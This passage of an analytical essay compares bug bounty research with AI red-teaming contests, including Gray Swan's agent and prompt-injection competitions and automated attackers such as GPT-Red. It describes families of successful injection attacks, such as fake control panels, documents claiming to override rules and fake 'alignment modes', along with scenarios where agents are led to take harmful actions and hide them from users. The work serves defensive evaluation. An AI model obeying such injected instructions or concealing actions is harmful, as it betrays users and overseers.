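Later studies have more data but mostly address other questions, so they test parts of the account but not the exponent of 1.10. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* provides figures for a rough comparison. In 2023 and 2024, Google's main and cloud programs received 957 distinct vulnerabilities from 487 researchers, while its abuse and open-source programs received 367 from 199. The first group had 2.4 times the researchers and 2.6 times the bugs, which gives an exponent of about 1.07. Two points with different targets and rewards can't establish a scaling law. But an exponent near 1 is expected if the average successful researcher finds about two bugs regardless of how many researchers take part.

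The steady decline after launch has less support. In *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, Walshe and Simpson plotted six large HackerOne programs. Four had an initial burst of discoveries, but apart from that the discovery rate stayed roughly constant in all six. The sample is small, and successful programs may sustain their rate by adding new products to search. Still, the curves look more like a launch burst followed by a steady rate than like a single power law.

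Wachs analyzed 124,172 public reports by 14,371 researchers to 502 organizations from 2014 to 2021. Among researchers with at least two reports in a year, the average number of reports per organization rose from between two and three in the early years to nearly four in 2020 and 2021. Wachs interprets this as specialization, with people returning to organizations they trust and know how to search. The rise seems inconsistent with a strong incentive to move on after a few finds. Familiarity with a target may offset some of the growing difficulty of finding bugs, or the organizations may have offered more to search.

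### A crowd or an elite

Maillart and colleagues advise programs to focus on recruiting new people rather than keeping those who have already done well. Their opponents say that a small elite does most of the useful work, so a company might as well hire them. The main evidence is "Fixing a Hole: The Labor Market for Bugs", a book chapter by Ryan Ellis, Keman Huang, Michael Siegel, Katie Moussouris and James Houghton, which covers 61 HackerOne programs over 23 months and Facebook's program over 45 months.

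Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* reports that the 7 percent of participants with ten or more bugs earned 1,622 bounties, while the other 93 percent earned 2,523. The top 1 percent (13 people) earned 435. Ellis and colleagues recommend attracting the top bug hunters with invitation-only programs, prices that rise with each valid report, and grants that pay even when no bug is found. Trail of Bits, a security consulting firm, thinks it is more practical for a company to hire consultants on terms it can control.

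People with fewer than ten finds earned 61 percent of the bounties, so these numbers don't show an elite finding most of the bugs. Trail of Bits says the most prolific people also report the most critical bugs, which would strengthen the case for an elite, but we can't confirm this from a count of bounties. Concentration looks greater across the platform as a whole, because prolific searchers work on many programs. Walshe and Simpson attribute 40,690 of almost 72,000 HackerOne reports (57 percent) to the top 100 users, and about a tenth to the top five.

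In Infosecurity Magazine's *Bug Bounties Aren't Silver Bullet for Better Security*, Marten Mickos, then HackerOne's chief executive, replied that the chapter used only a fragment of the company's data. He conceded that productivity follows a power law, with top performers orders of magnitude ahead of newcomers, but said that many newcomers rise quickly. Moussouris, who had built Microsoft's bounty program, answered that "many eyes" was a convenient myth. Her earlier research had concluded that bounties suit newer software. BizTech Magazine's *Bug Bounties Aren't Always the Best Solution for Software Vulnerabilities* (2015) reported that the researchers thought better tools were more effective than more people for mature software.

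Both companies have something to sell. They agree that a few people are far more productive than the rest, but disagree about whether a company can do without the others. Shares of bounties don't settle this, because the first person to report a bug gets the credit. A veteran might have found a newcomer's bug a week later, and newcomers might have found many of the veteran's easier ones.

A large open crowd is also a way to find the best people if a company can't identify them in advance. There is some evidence that it can, since the top 1 percent submitted bugs to nearly five programs each on average, which suggests skill more than luck. When Google raised its rewards in 2024, it attracted a few highly productive researchers, but the total number of newcomers didn't rise. A better test would be to rank researchers by their finds in one year and measure what share of the next year's finds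 came from the same people.

The best argument for adding outsiders is that they find different kinds of vulnerabilities than staff do. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) analyzed 25,358 valid security reports for Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser, and 6,066 for Firefox. Reports from staff and outsiders differed significantly in the type of weakness, the component affected and the severity. In Chromium, staff most often reported reads or writes outside a block of memory, while outsiders most often reported the use of memory that the program had already released. Both groups searched the same software, so this is better evidence that they complement each other than a comparison across programs would be. However, the study doesn't separate the effect of mindset from the effects of tools, access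 and assignments, and it provides little evidence of how much each additional outsider adds when many are already searching.

### Duplicates as a cost of crowd size

When two people find the same flaw, the second usually isn't paid, and the company has to read both reports. The annual figures from Atefi and colleagues don't show duplicates becoming more common as crowds grow, although one would expect them to. The table gives duplicates as a share of all valid reports, including those by staff.

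| Year | Chromium: outside reports | Chromium: duplicates | Firefox: outside reports | Firefox: duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 741 | 20.5% | 196 | 22.5% |
| 2015 | 801 | 20.5% | 236 | 21.1% |
| 2018 | 1,164 | 15.6% | 169 | 18.5% |
| 2021 | 1,665 | 13.3% | 88 | 8.8% |

Chromium's outside reports more than doubled while its share of duplicates fell by a third. Firefox's share of duplicates also fell, but its outside reports dwindled. Adding searchers may still raise the share of duplicates, since the number of reports is only a proxy for the number of searchers, and browser makers constantly add code and repair flaws. But a company can't assume that a growing program will be overwhelmed by duplicate reports of genuine flaws.

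Returns also depend on how difficult the target is. Chromium's stable releases, the versions ordinary people use, had more than six times as many outside reporters as development versions (1,297 against 198), and their flaws stayed open more than six times as long (81 days on average against 12). Yet the share of flaws that somebody found again was only twice as high (8.6 percent against 4.3). Atefi and colleagues infer that the flaws left in stable releases are harder to find, because earlier testing has removed the easy ones.

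Bounty platforms record more waste than these figures suggest, because they count every submission. SecurityWeek reported old Bugcrowd figures in which roughly 40 percent of submissions to public programs were duplicates and another 35 percent were invalid. The signal-to-noise ratio was 18 percent in public programs and 36 percent in invitation-only ones. Invitations change both the size and quality of the crowd, so the doubling isn't due to size alone.

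Software can reduce the time reviewers spend on duplicate reports. HackerOne reports in *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal* that its tool for spotting duplicates gave correct recommendations 80 to 95 percent of the time, with people checking them. The tool doesn't save any of the time the second finder spent. Still, paying only the winner may be the best way to get a flaw found. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models a search by people of differing ability and finds that a single prize maximizes the chance that somebody succeeds, though it is not always best for the organizer.

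### When searchers share the same models

Most of this evidence predates the widespread use of language models to find bugs. That use makes the number of searchers a poorer guide to how varied their searches are. In April 2026, Clemens Lang wrote on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaw within the embargo period, when developers keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix. Another participant, Jacob Bachmeyer, advised treating any flaw found this way as already publicly known. Lang gave no rate, so this is an anecdote, but it is what one would expect if people who use the same model share its strengths and blind spots.

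Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, makes the same argument for human crowds in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (2026). She writes that running one model a hundred times gives variations of one kind, while thousands of independent researchers offer starting points that no model shares. She points out that researchers earned more than $47 million through the platform in the first half of 2026, over 25 percent more than a year earlier. These earnings show continuing demand for the platform's researchers, but many of them also use the models, so the figures don't separate the human contribution from that of the models.

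Meanwhile, bounties open to everyone have become more burdensome to run. Sophos notes that the maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, ended its cash rewards in January 2026. By October, Google had suspended its open-source bounty because the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) reports that the company has promised an update in early 2027. HackerOne now gives priority to reports from researchers with a record of valid, reproducible and original finds. Sprague says that a sharp newcomer should still be able to climb quickly, but acknowledges that reports from people without such a record wait longer.

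## Adding time: how a target yields over weeks and years

Maillart and colleagues found that the number of flaws found each week in a bounty program falls roughly as time to the power −0.4, but this decline reflects several effects. Searchers learn the target, which raises the yield, and use up the easy flaws, which lowers it. The owners also repair old code and add new code, so after a year the target has changed somewhat. Studies of published vulnerabilities can partly separate these effects, although hardly any record how much work the searchers did.

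### Learning the target

*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) found that new software releases tend to yield flaws slowly at first. The study matched 700 releases of 38 popular programs, including operating systems, browsers and servers, with the dates on which exploitable vulnerabilities became public. The median wait for the first vulnerability was 110 days. In 62 percent of releases, that wait was longer than the further wait for the second, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54. Clark and colleagues call the period before the first vulnerability the honeymoon. It suggests that searchers need time to learn a new release, since otherwise they would find flaws fastest in the first weeks, when the easy ones were still there.

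The effect is real but modest. If vulnerabilities turned up at a constant rate, the wait for the first would be longer than the wait from the first to the second in half of all releases. If the rate after the first find were 1.54 times the rate before it, the first wait would be longer in 1.54/2.54 of releases, or 61 percent, which is almost exactly the observed share. The 700 releases are also not independent tests, because one vulnerability can be the first reported in several neighboring versions.

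Clark and colleagues attribute the honeymoon mainly to unfamiliarity. In 77 percent of cases, the first vulnerability reported in a release also affected earlier versions, so it had already been missed at least once and was hardly an obvious flaw in new code. The honeymoon ratio was also almost twice as high for vulnerabilities new to the release as for inherited ones, which is what one would expect if people who know the old code have a head start. But Clark and colleagues acknowledge other possible causes. The first find may attract more searchers, for example, or leave behind tools that make the second easier. A new release also has few users at first, and probably few attackers.

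Defenders can't count on the honeymoon, because in about a fifth of cases the developers shipped a release with a vulnerability that was already public. Including those cases reduces the median wait to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0. Clark and colleagues are right to exclude them when studying how people learn, since nobody had to search for those flaws. The 110 days also don't measure labor, since a few people may have worked for a week each or hundreds may have worked throughout. The break-in experiments that Jonsson and Olovsson analyzed come closer to measuring labor. Attackers in those experiments rarely succeeded while they were learning the system.

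### Do the flaws run out?

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), asked whether finding and fixing vulnerabilities leaves noticeably fewer of them. If it does, discoveries in any one version of a program should become rarer as that version ages. Rescorla took the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, and counted how many were found each quarter in Windows NT 4.0 (111 in total), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). None showed a statistically significant trend. Rescorla then grouped vulnerabilities by the year in which they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and the rate of discovery clearly declined only for the 1999 group.

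Pooling all 1,391 usable vulnerabilities did produce a decline. Rescorla gives its half-life as about 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another, while the fitted curve implies 2.8. Pooling exaggerates the decline, however, because recent programs have not existed long enough to yield any old vulnerabilities. The same curve implies that there were originally 1,521 vulnerabilities, of which searchers had already found 91 percent. This estimate is not very reliable, because the curve assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find.

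The discovery rate may have fallen even without a significant trend. The best-fitting line for Solaris falls by about 40 percent over seven years, from 4.8 vulnerabilities a quarter to 2.8. The line for Windows NT rises slightly, but its margin of error is wide enough to include a fall of two-thirds. Rescorla concluded only that the data could not rule out a constant rate.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), replied with a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They followed it for 7.5 years and 15 versions, starting with version 2.3 in May 1998. They went through the source code's history to find when each vulnerability had entered, instead of relying on a database's list of affected versions. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported, 87 were already in the code at the start. Reports of these original vulnerabilities fell from 58 in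 the first half of the study to 28 in the second.

| | Rescorla | Ozment and Schechter |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Single versions of four operating systems | Original code of OpenBSD |
| Vulnerabilities | 39 to 111 per system | 87 |
| Period covered | About 3 to 7 years | 7.5 years |
| Source of dates | Affected versions listed in ICAT | Source code history |
| Result | No significant trend | Reports fell by half |

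Doubling the time multiplied the OpenBSD total by about 1.5, which gives a scaling exponent of 0.57. That is close to the 0.6 implied by the bounty programs' decay. The match may be a coincidence, because the exponent comes from only two points and the developers had audited the code before the study began.

Part of the disagreement comes from the length of the studies. Rescorla had only about three years of data on FreeBSD and Red Hat. In OpenBSD the decline became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year, so a three-year study of OpenBSD would probably have found no significant decline either. Ozment had earlier analyzed a smaller OpenBSD data set. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* acknowledges in a note that the later study found the decline was slower and began later than the earlier analysis had predicted.

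Ozment and Schechter blame the ICAT data for some of the difference, because ICAT often omits old versions that were also vulnerable. These omissions add noise, but as Rescorla points out, they also make vulnerabilities look younger than they are, which should create a false appearance of decline. Better dates alone would therefore not obviously have changed Rescorla's result. The choice of target probably matters more. OpenBSD's developers had made a sustained effort to remove flaws, while Windows NT may have attracted more attackers as more people came to use it.

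Neither study could adjust for effort. If twice as many people search and the number of finds stays constant, each find takes twice as much work, so flaws are becoming scarcer. Counts can also fall because people lose interest, even when the remaining flaws are no harder to find. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that the number of people submitting security fixes to Mozilla and the web server Tomcat moved in proportion to the number of fixes. A count of fixes may therefore largely reflect how many people are working.

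### New code and long-lived flaws

Even if the original flaws run out, developers keep adding new ones. More than a third of the vulnerabilities in Ozment and Schechter's study (53 of 140) entered OpenBSD after the study period began. Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the record to 2020 in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They collected 114 OpenBSD vulnerabilities from after the earlier study, or about 8 a year, compared with about 19 a year during it. Known vulnerabilities per line of code fell in almost every release, but in newly written code they fluctuated without clear improvement. The gains therefore seem to come from repairing old code rather than writing better new code.

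Recent releases also look safer than they are, because nobody has yet found all their flaws. In Shi and colleagues' data, the median vulnerability went unpatched for 477 days in OpenBSD and 308 in Firefox. A tenth of those in OpenBSD went unpatched for more than seven years.

Ozment and Schechter reported a median of at least 961 days, but for the original code only, and they chose the earliest possible date whenever they were unsure. Shi and colleagues' main estimate instead starts the clock at the most recent change to any line that the patch altered. The choice of starting date can greatly change the result. One OpenBSD patch deleted 64 lines, of which 63 were a few months old and one was more than eight years old, so the vulnerability's lifetime could be either. All these medians are also too low because they leave out flaws that nobody has found yet.

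### When somebody else finds the same flaw

The rate of rediscovery also indicates how many flaws are left. Rescorla reasoned that if very many flaws remain and each is equally likely to be found next, a second searcher will almost never find the one the first has just found. Two studies from 2017 measured how often rediscovery happens and got very different results.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 vulnerability records, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted those that two or more parties had separately reported. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, for the US research institute RAND) studied about 200 zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. These zero-days came from a company that sells them to governments, according to Benton's *Malware Attacks Used by US Government Retain Potency for Many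 Years*.

| Sample | Vulnerabilities | Found by a second party | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 352 | 21.9% | Until public notice |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% | Until public notice |
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% | Until public notice |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% | Until public notice |
| RAND's zero-days | About 200 | 5.7% | One year |

Herr and colleagues' overall rediscovery rate is 12.7 percent, a little over twice RAND's, but the gap is much wider over similar periods. Someone else had reported 6.9 percent of the Chrome vulnerabilities in their sample within a month. For RAND's sample, CyberScoop reports a rate of only 0.87 percent after 90 days, and 40 percent after 14 years.

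The samples contain different kinds of flaws. Herr and colleagues' records include any serious flaw that people reported to the maker, often while many others were searching the same product. Google's own automated testing counted as one of the finders if an outsider found the same flaw. An exploit seller stocks flaws it expects to stay secret, which are presumably harder to find. Figures that Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues suggest that such selection affects how often a flaw is found twice. Of its most severe bugs, 16.9 percent had a second finder, compared with 28.1 percent in the next tier down.

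Both rates are probably too low. Herr and colleagues stop counting once a patch is public, because nobody then has much reason to report the flaw again. Their count also depends on records that credit every finder. Two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. RAND could compare its private collection only with public disclosures, as Ablon acknowledges. If a criminal group or another government had found the same flaw and kept quiet, RAND would have counted it as undiscovered.

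The zero-days RAND studied lasted 6.9 years on average. Some disappeared when the maker happened to rewrite the code, so the figure doesn't measure how long it took somebody else to find them. Not every seller's stock lasts that long. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, put the average closer to one year, with a maximum of three.

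These rates help explain why the evidence on exhaustion looks contradictory. With a mixture of easy and hard flaws, several people can find the same easy ones within weeks while a large stock of hard ones barely shrinks. Rescorla thought this likely too. If all flaws were equally hard to find, frequent rediscovery would instead mean that few were left and that finds should soon become rare.

### Old flaws and AI searchers

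After decades of human search, well-studied code may have few flaws left, or people may have found only the flaws they were able to notice. AI-assisted audits can test which is true, because they search differently and should still find little if few flaws remain.

*SoK* describes a jump in reports of decade-old bugs in 2026, which suggests that people had missed many flaws, although cheaper searching may explain part of the jump. In the Windows kernel experiment, Opus kept finding bugs after Grok had nearly stopped, which suggests that different searchers find different flaws.

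OpenAI's Codex Security independently identified vulnerable code patterns in the network program dnsmasq that matched four of six vulnerabilities its developers later fixed together in 2026. That two-thirds overlap is far above any rediscovery rate in Herr and colleagues' data, but six vulnerabilities are too few for a reliable rate, and a matching pattern is weaker evidence than a working attack. Still, if a new method makes a batch of old flaws findable, everyone who has the method will tend to find the same ones.

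OpenBSD's original code would allow a stricter test. Ozment and Schechter fitted a logarithmic curve to the vulnerabilities found in it, and the expected rate of discovery fell from 0.051 a day in 1998 to 0.024 in 2005. Extended to 2026, the curve predicts three or four a year. If AI audits found dozens in that code within a year, human searchers had been running out of flaws they could see while many others remained. Finding only a handful would mean that the rate fell mostly because few flaws were left. A fair comparison would also have to include the cost of all the audits, even those that found nothing.

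The evidence so far favors the view that people had exhausted only what they could see.

### Targets that last only months

AI developers replace their models within months, so searchers have much less time than they had with OpenBSD. In the 1,110-flaw example, one tester working full-time for six months, or about 1,000 hours, would find only 7.5 percent of the flaws before the developer replaced the model. More testers would find more in that time, but they would also spend more hours in total on learning.

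When a target is replaced, how much ground searchers lose depends on what carries over. After 7.5 years, 61 percent of OpenBSD's code was still unchanged from the original version, so knowledge of the old code stayed useful for a long time. A newly trained model has no equivalent of unchanged lines of code. It may still share weaknesses with its predecessor if the developer used similar training data and safeguards, and testers keep their general skills even when particular wordings stop working. Testers can measure some of this carryover with little effort by running every attack that worked on the old model against the new one. This is worth doing before launch because software makers habitually ship releases with publicly known holes.

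Frequently replacing models can also hide the fact that testers are running out of flaws to find in each one. If every new model brings new easy flaws, testers will keep finding them at a steady rate, and the yearly totals will look as flat as Rescorla's. A developer would need to plot finds against hours worked, separately for each model, to detect the decline.

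## Who finds the flaws in jailbreak competitions

AI developers who have only months to test a model can have many people test it at once through a public jailbreak competition. The competition's log also gives a better record of effort than a bug bounty does. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic led by Deep Ganguli paid crowdworkers to attack language models. In 2023, HackAPrompt invited the public to try prompt injection, and DEF CON, a hacker convention, hosted a large public red-teaming event. Gray Swan, an AI security company, held its first contest in September and October 2024, when 631 people made 100,000 attempts on 25 models for $40,000 in prizes. Two of its later contests drew more attempts, and the published analyses of them give more detail about who found which flaws.

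### Two Gray Swan contests

The Agent Red Teaming Challenge ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Contestants tried to make AI agents break their own rules in 44 simulated jobs. In one, they tried to get another patient's records from an agent acting as a medical clerk. Contestants could write to the agent directly or hide instructions in material it would read. New scenarios appeared each week. Automated judges ruled on submissions, and human experts heard appeals. The prizes rewarded speed and first breaks as well as the total number of breaks.

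Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models about 1.8 million times and succeeded over 62,000 times, or about 3.4 times per 100 attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives a higher overall success rate, 12.7 percent, because it divides by user sessions, which can contain several attempts. Hidden instructions worked in 27.1 percent of sessions and direct requests in 5.7 percent.

Every model failed in every scenario. To build a benchmark, the organizers filtered the successful attacks with a stricter judge and kept up to five for each pairing of model and scenario. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, they kept 4,700 of a possible 4,840, so nearly every pairing had produced at least five attacks that passed the stricter judge. By the end, more searching could have added little except new ways to break scenarios that contestants had already broken.

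The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which Dziemian and colleagues analyzed in March 2026, set a harder task. Contestants could attack only by hiding instructions in emails, code or web pages, and in most scenarios an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and concealed it from the user in its reply. The contest lasted three weeks and had 41 scenarios, but the main results exclude four from a pilot round. The 13 models appeared under random pseudonyms. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded.

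| | Agent challenge | Injection arena |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Breaks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attempts per participant | About 900 | 585 |
| Breaks per participant | About 31 | 19 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |

### The busiest fifty people

Almost no users were close to the averages in the table. In the injection arena, the top 50 users, about 11 percent of the field, accounted for roughly 88 percent of attempts, submissions and breaks. They averaged about 4,800 attempts and 150 breaks, while the other 414 users averaged 79 attempts and 2.5 breaks.

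Discoveries look less concentrated in bug bounties than in the jailbreak contest. On HackerOne, the 7 percent of participants who found ten or more bugs earned 39 percent of the bounties. Part of the difference arises because the contest counts everyone who took part, while bounty records leave out people who earned nothing.

Dziemian and colleagues say that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, but the totals they report show a difference in effort rather than skill. If the busiest 50 participants made 88 percent of the attempts and no more than about 88 percent of the breaks, their success rate per attempt was no higher than everyone else's. They tried about 60 times as often, and at well over 200 attempts a day each, they were probably sending many variations of the same texts. The best participants could still have been more skilled than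 these totals suggest if they chose the hardest models and scenarios. Separating skill from effort would require comparing different people's success rates on the same model and scenario.

The average of 19 breaks per person is a misleading guide to what new recruits would add. If another 464 people joined and all behaved like the 414 occasional contributors, breaks would rise by about 1,160, or 13 percent. If the newcomers instead included heavy contributors in the same proportion as before, breaks would double. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, because the keenest people have likely joined already. Recruiting at random is risky for a small team, because ten people drawn from the arena's field would have a 32 percent chance of including none of the top 50.

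Many people who sign up never start. Bozdemir and Bertollo, in *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF*, describe a ten-day contest with 11 challenges where only 217 of 504 registrants were active. Recruiting 500 testers might therefore bring in about 200 who do anything, of whom perhaps 25 do most of the work.

### What one expert can add

An expert may find an attack that works in many scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attacks that succeeded in at least three scenarios with nearly the same wording.

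| Family | Scenarios | Models | Attacks | People who wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated world with a fake control panel | 21 | 9 | 63 | 1 |
| Formal document that claims to replace the rules | 8 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| Visually formatted list of overriding rules | 7 | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Fake "alignment modes" | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Harmless opening followed by commands | 3 | 9 | 19 | 9 |

Four different people wrote the first four families. One of them produced a text that worked, with small changes, in half of the scenarios. But the defender may have learned nothing new from the typical occasional contributor's two or three breaks.

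Other people among the 464 could still have thought of the same ideas. Dziemian and colleagues grouped the attacks by similarity of wording, so one person's edits of a single text form a family, while thirty people who express the same idea in their own words may not. Contestants framed their attacks as simulations, games or fiction more than 9,000 times, but versions that worked almost everywhere were rare. These attempts succeeded 3.7 percent of the time, only slightly above the overall rate of 3.2 percent.

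Attackers with the same habits mostly find the same flaws, and four different people produced the single-author families. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore probably do better with several strong attackers who work differently than with one top attacker or a large group of occasional testers.

Strong attackers are hard to identify in advance. According to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), the top performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom no employer searching résumés for security experts would have found. An open contest, like an open bounty, can reveal such people, and it costs little, since the prize pools in the two Gray Swan contests come to less than $5 per break.

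### Why breaks keep rising in a straight line

Dziemian and colleagues plotted each model's breaks against the number of attempts on it. The lines are nearly straight, so the number of breaks per attempt stayed about the same throughout the contest. A manager could easily conclude that the flaws had not begun to run out.

But the lines would be straight even if contestants had stopped finding new flaws. In the rate model, every unrepaired flaw keeps producing breaks at a constant rate, and nothing in the published account suggests that developers repaired the models during the contest. Contestants could reuse a text that worked, and since the organizers removed only exact copies, changing one word was enough for it to count as a new break. The second main wave also added new scenarios where contestants could use their old templates.

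The curves show signs of this reuse. Contestants began breaking Gemini 2.5 Pro, SecAlign 70B and Qwen3 VL 235B faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because they had found strategies that worked and were reusing them. Sharp rises for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 coincided with the discovery of widely usable templates. Something similar may have happened in the agent challenge. OpenAI's o3 was added late, after contestants had spent weeks practicing on other models, and the organizers warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it.

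To reuse one template from the agent challenge, an attacker only had to insert a different harmful request each time. The template worked in 58 percent of the 44 scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, or about 26, and in 33 percent on Llama 3.3 70B. A count of breaks would therefore include dozens that came from a single idea.

Some breaks also depend on luck. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, many failed, though at least half of the reruns succeeded for the Claude and GPT families. The organizers could judge each attack only once per model. With more than a quarter of a million attempts, some weak attacks will succeed once and rarely again.

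Breaks per attempt are more useful for comparing models. CAISI, the US government center that helped analyze the arena's data, stresses in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* how sharply the models differed. Most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and their order stayed largely stable during the contest, so the ranking is probably sound. The same data can't show what extra attackers add. Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relation between how often attacks on a model succeeded and how many attackers it faced, but that range is too narrow to reveal one. A larger crowd would also probably increase the number of breaks rather than the rate per attempt.

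### Counting scenarios instead of breaks

The share of scenarios broken at least once is harder to inflate by repetition, because a hundred variations on one success still count once. It gives a very different comparison between the arena's most and least robust models. The break counts here are estimates from the published rates.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 19,600 | 12,000 |
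| Breaks | About 1,670 | About 60 |
| Scenarios broken, out of 37 | 37 | 13 (35%) |
| Breaks per broken scenario | About 45 | About 5 |

Gemini had about 28 times as many breaks as Opus but fewer than three times as many broken scenarios. Contestants had already broken every scenario on Gemini, so any further breaks could only be repeats. Many scenarios on Opus were still unbroken.

The 60 breaks on Opus were also concentrated in 13 of the 37 scenarios. If they had fallen at random on equally difficult scenarios, they would have hit about 30. Some scenarios may have been much harder than others, or contestants who broke one may have kept submitting variations of the same break. In either case, a steady rise in total breaks is weak evidence of how quickly contestants were breaking new scenarios.

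The other 24 scenarios may still have been insecure. The 12,000 attempts average about 320 per scenario. If 320 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.9 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Contestants chose their own targets, so some scenarios probably had far fewer than 320 attempts, which makes the evidence for their security weaker. Developers should report the number of attempts on each unbroken scenario.

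Counting scenarios doesn't give the number of flaws either, because one flaw can make many scenarios vulnerable, as with the simulated-world template, and one scenario may be vulnerable through several flaws. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes an experiment with automated attack tools in which both measures were misleading. Two tools attacked the same small model on 560 practice tasks, and the researchers then retrained the model on each tool's successful attacks.

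| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Working attacks found | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Retrained model's worst result against new attacks | 19 of 40 tasks hijacked | 11 of 40 tasks hijacked |

PISmith broke twice as many tasks and found more working attacks, yet the model trained on its attacks was easier to hijack. The researchers think this is at least partly because such tools reuse a working trick with different wording across many tasks. A difference of eight tasks out of 40 could be partly chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups they tried. The attackers were programs, so the result may not apply to people, but contestants who earn prizes for the number of breaks have a similar reason to repeat themselves.

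### All participants against the best one

A contest run for *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) lets us compare a crowd with its members. The paper tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges, attacking some of these defenses as well as undefended models. They wrote text for an agent to encounter during a simulated task and watched what the agent did. A success earned 5,000 points minus one for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the shortest successful text in each challenge won $200. These rules encouraged people to shorten attacks that already worked.

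Nasr and colleagues also built an automated search, in which a language model kept rewriting attacks in response to feedback. People and the search attacked 29 of the same scenarios.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% | 29 |
| Best person who tried all 29 | 75% | 22 |
| Automated search | 69% | 20 |

Even the best of these individuals missed about seven scenarios that somebody else broke. This supports using several people but doesn't show how many are needed. The pool counted as successful on a scenario if anyone in it succeeded, so it could reach 100 percent even if most of its members were weak. If 500 people worked independently and each had only a 1 percent chance of breaking a given scenario, at least one of them would break it 99 percent of the time. Four people who each broke 75 percent of scenarios would do just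 as well if their failures were unrelated, with about a 90 percent chance of breaking all 29 between them.

Those two explanations would lead to very different hiring decisions. The organizers could tell them apart with the random-group check suggested for bounty records, counting the scenarios broken by random groups of 2, 5, 10 or 50 participants, then repeating the count with only the most active participants. If five of them together had broken every scenario, the hundreds of other participants would have added little beyond helping the organizers identify those five.

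It is much less certain that the best person outperforms the automated search. The gap between them is about two scenarios, and only three people tried all 29. The search beat the other two. Contestants also put more effort into some scenarios than others, and Nasr and colleagues say the comparison would be more reliable if everyone had made the same number of attempts on each. The comparison also excludes anyone who didn't try every scenario, and the best attacker in the contest may have been one of them.

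Contestants had a harder goal than the search, because they had to get the agent to finish both the user's task and the attacker's, while the search needed only the attacker's. But the contestants had far more attempts between them. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if any participant succeeded within a given number of attempts per person. If 400 people make 50 attempts each, they make 20,000 in total, while the search had one run of at most 800 attempts on each scenario.

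The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts, and its results varied a lot from run to run. Nasr and colleagues expect several independent runs to do significantly better than one. If failures were unrelated, a second run would raise the success rate from 69 percent to about 90 percent, but the actual gain would be smaller because runs tend to fail on the same hard targets. In a larger test without added defenses, the search succeeded on every task with Gemini 2.5 Pro but on only 75 percent with GPT-5 Mini.

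Human contestants also succeeded very rarely against some targets. In one travel task, their success rate against GPT-5 rounds to 0.0 percent of submissions. If they succeeded there at all, a slightly smaller group might not have.

### Automated attackers and a smaller pool of people

By July 2026, automated attackers had improved greatly. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model the company trained to attack other models. The training used as much computing power as some of the company's largest training runs of that kind. On a copy of the injection arena with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red broke 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human red-teamers.

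OpenAI's figure of 13 percent for humans seems too low to represent what the original contestants achieved. The arena's benchmark contains 109 successful attacks on GPT-5.1, with at most nine from any one scenario, so contestants must have broken at least 13 of the 37 scenarios. That is more than a third, even though GPT-5.1 took part only in the second wave. OpenAI's figure may come from fewer people, less time or a stricter count. GPT-Red's lead is still so large that paying many people to try ordinary variations on known attacks now looks like poor value.

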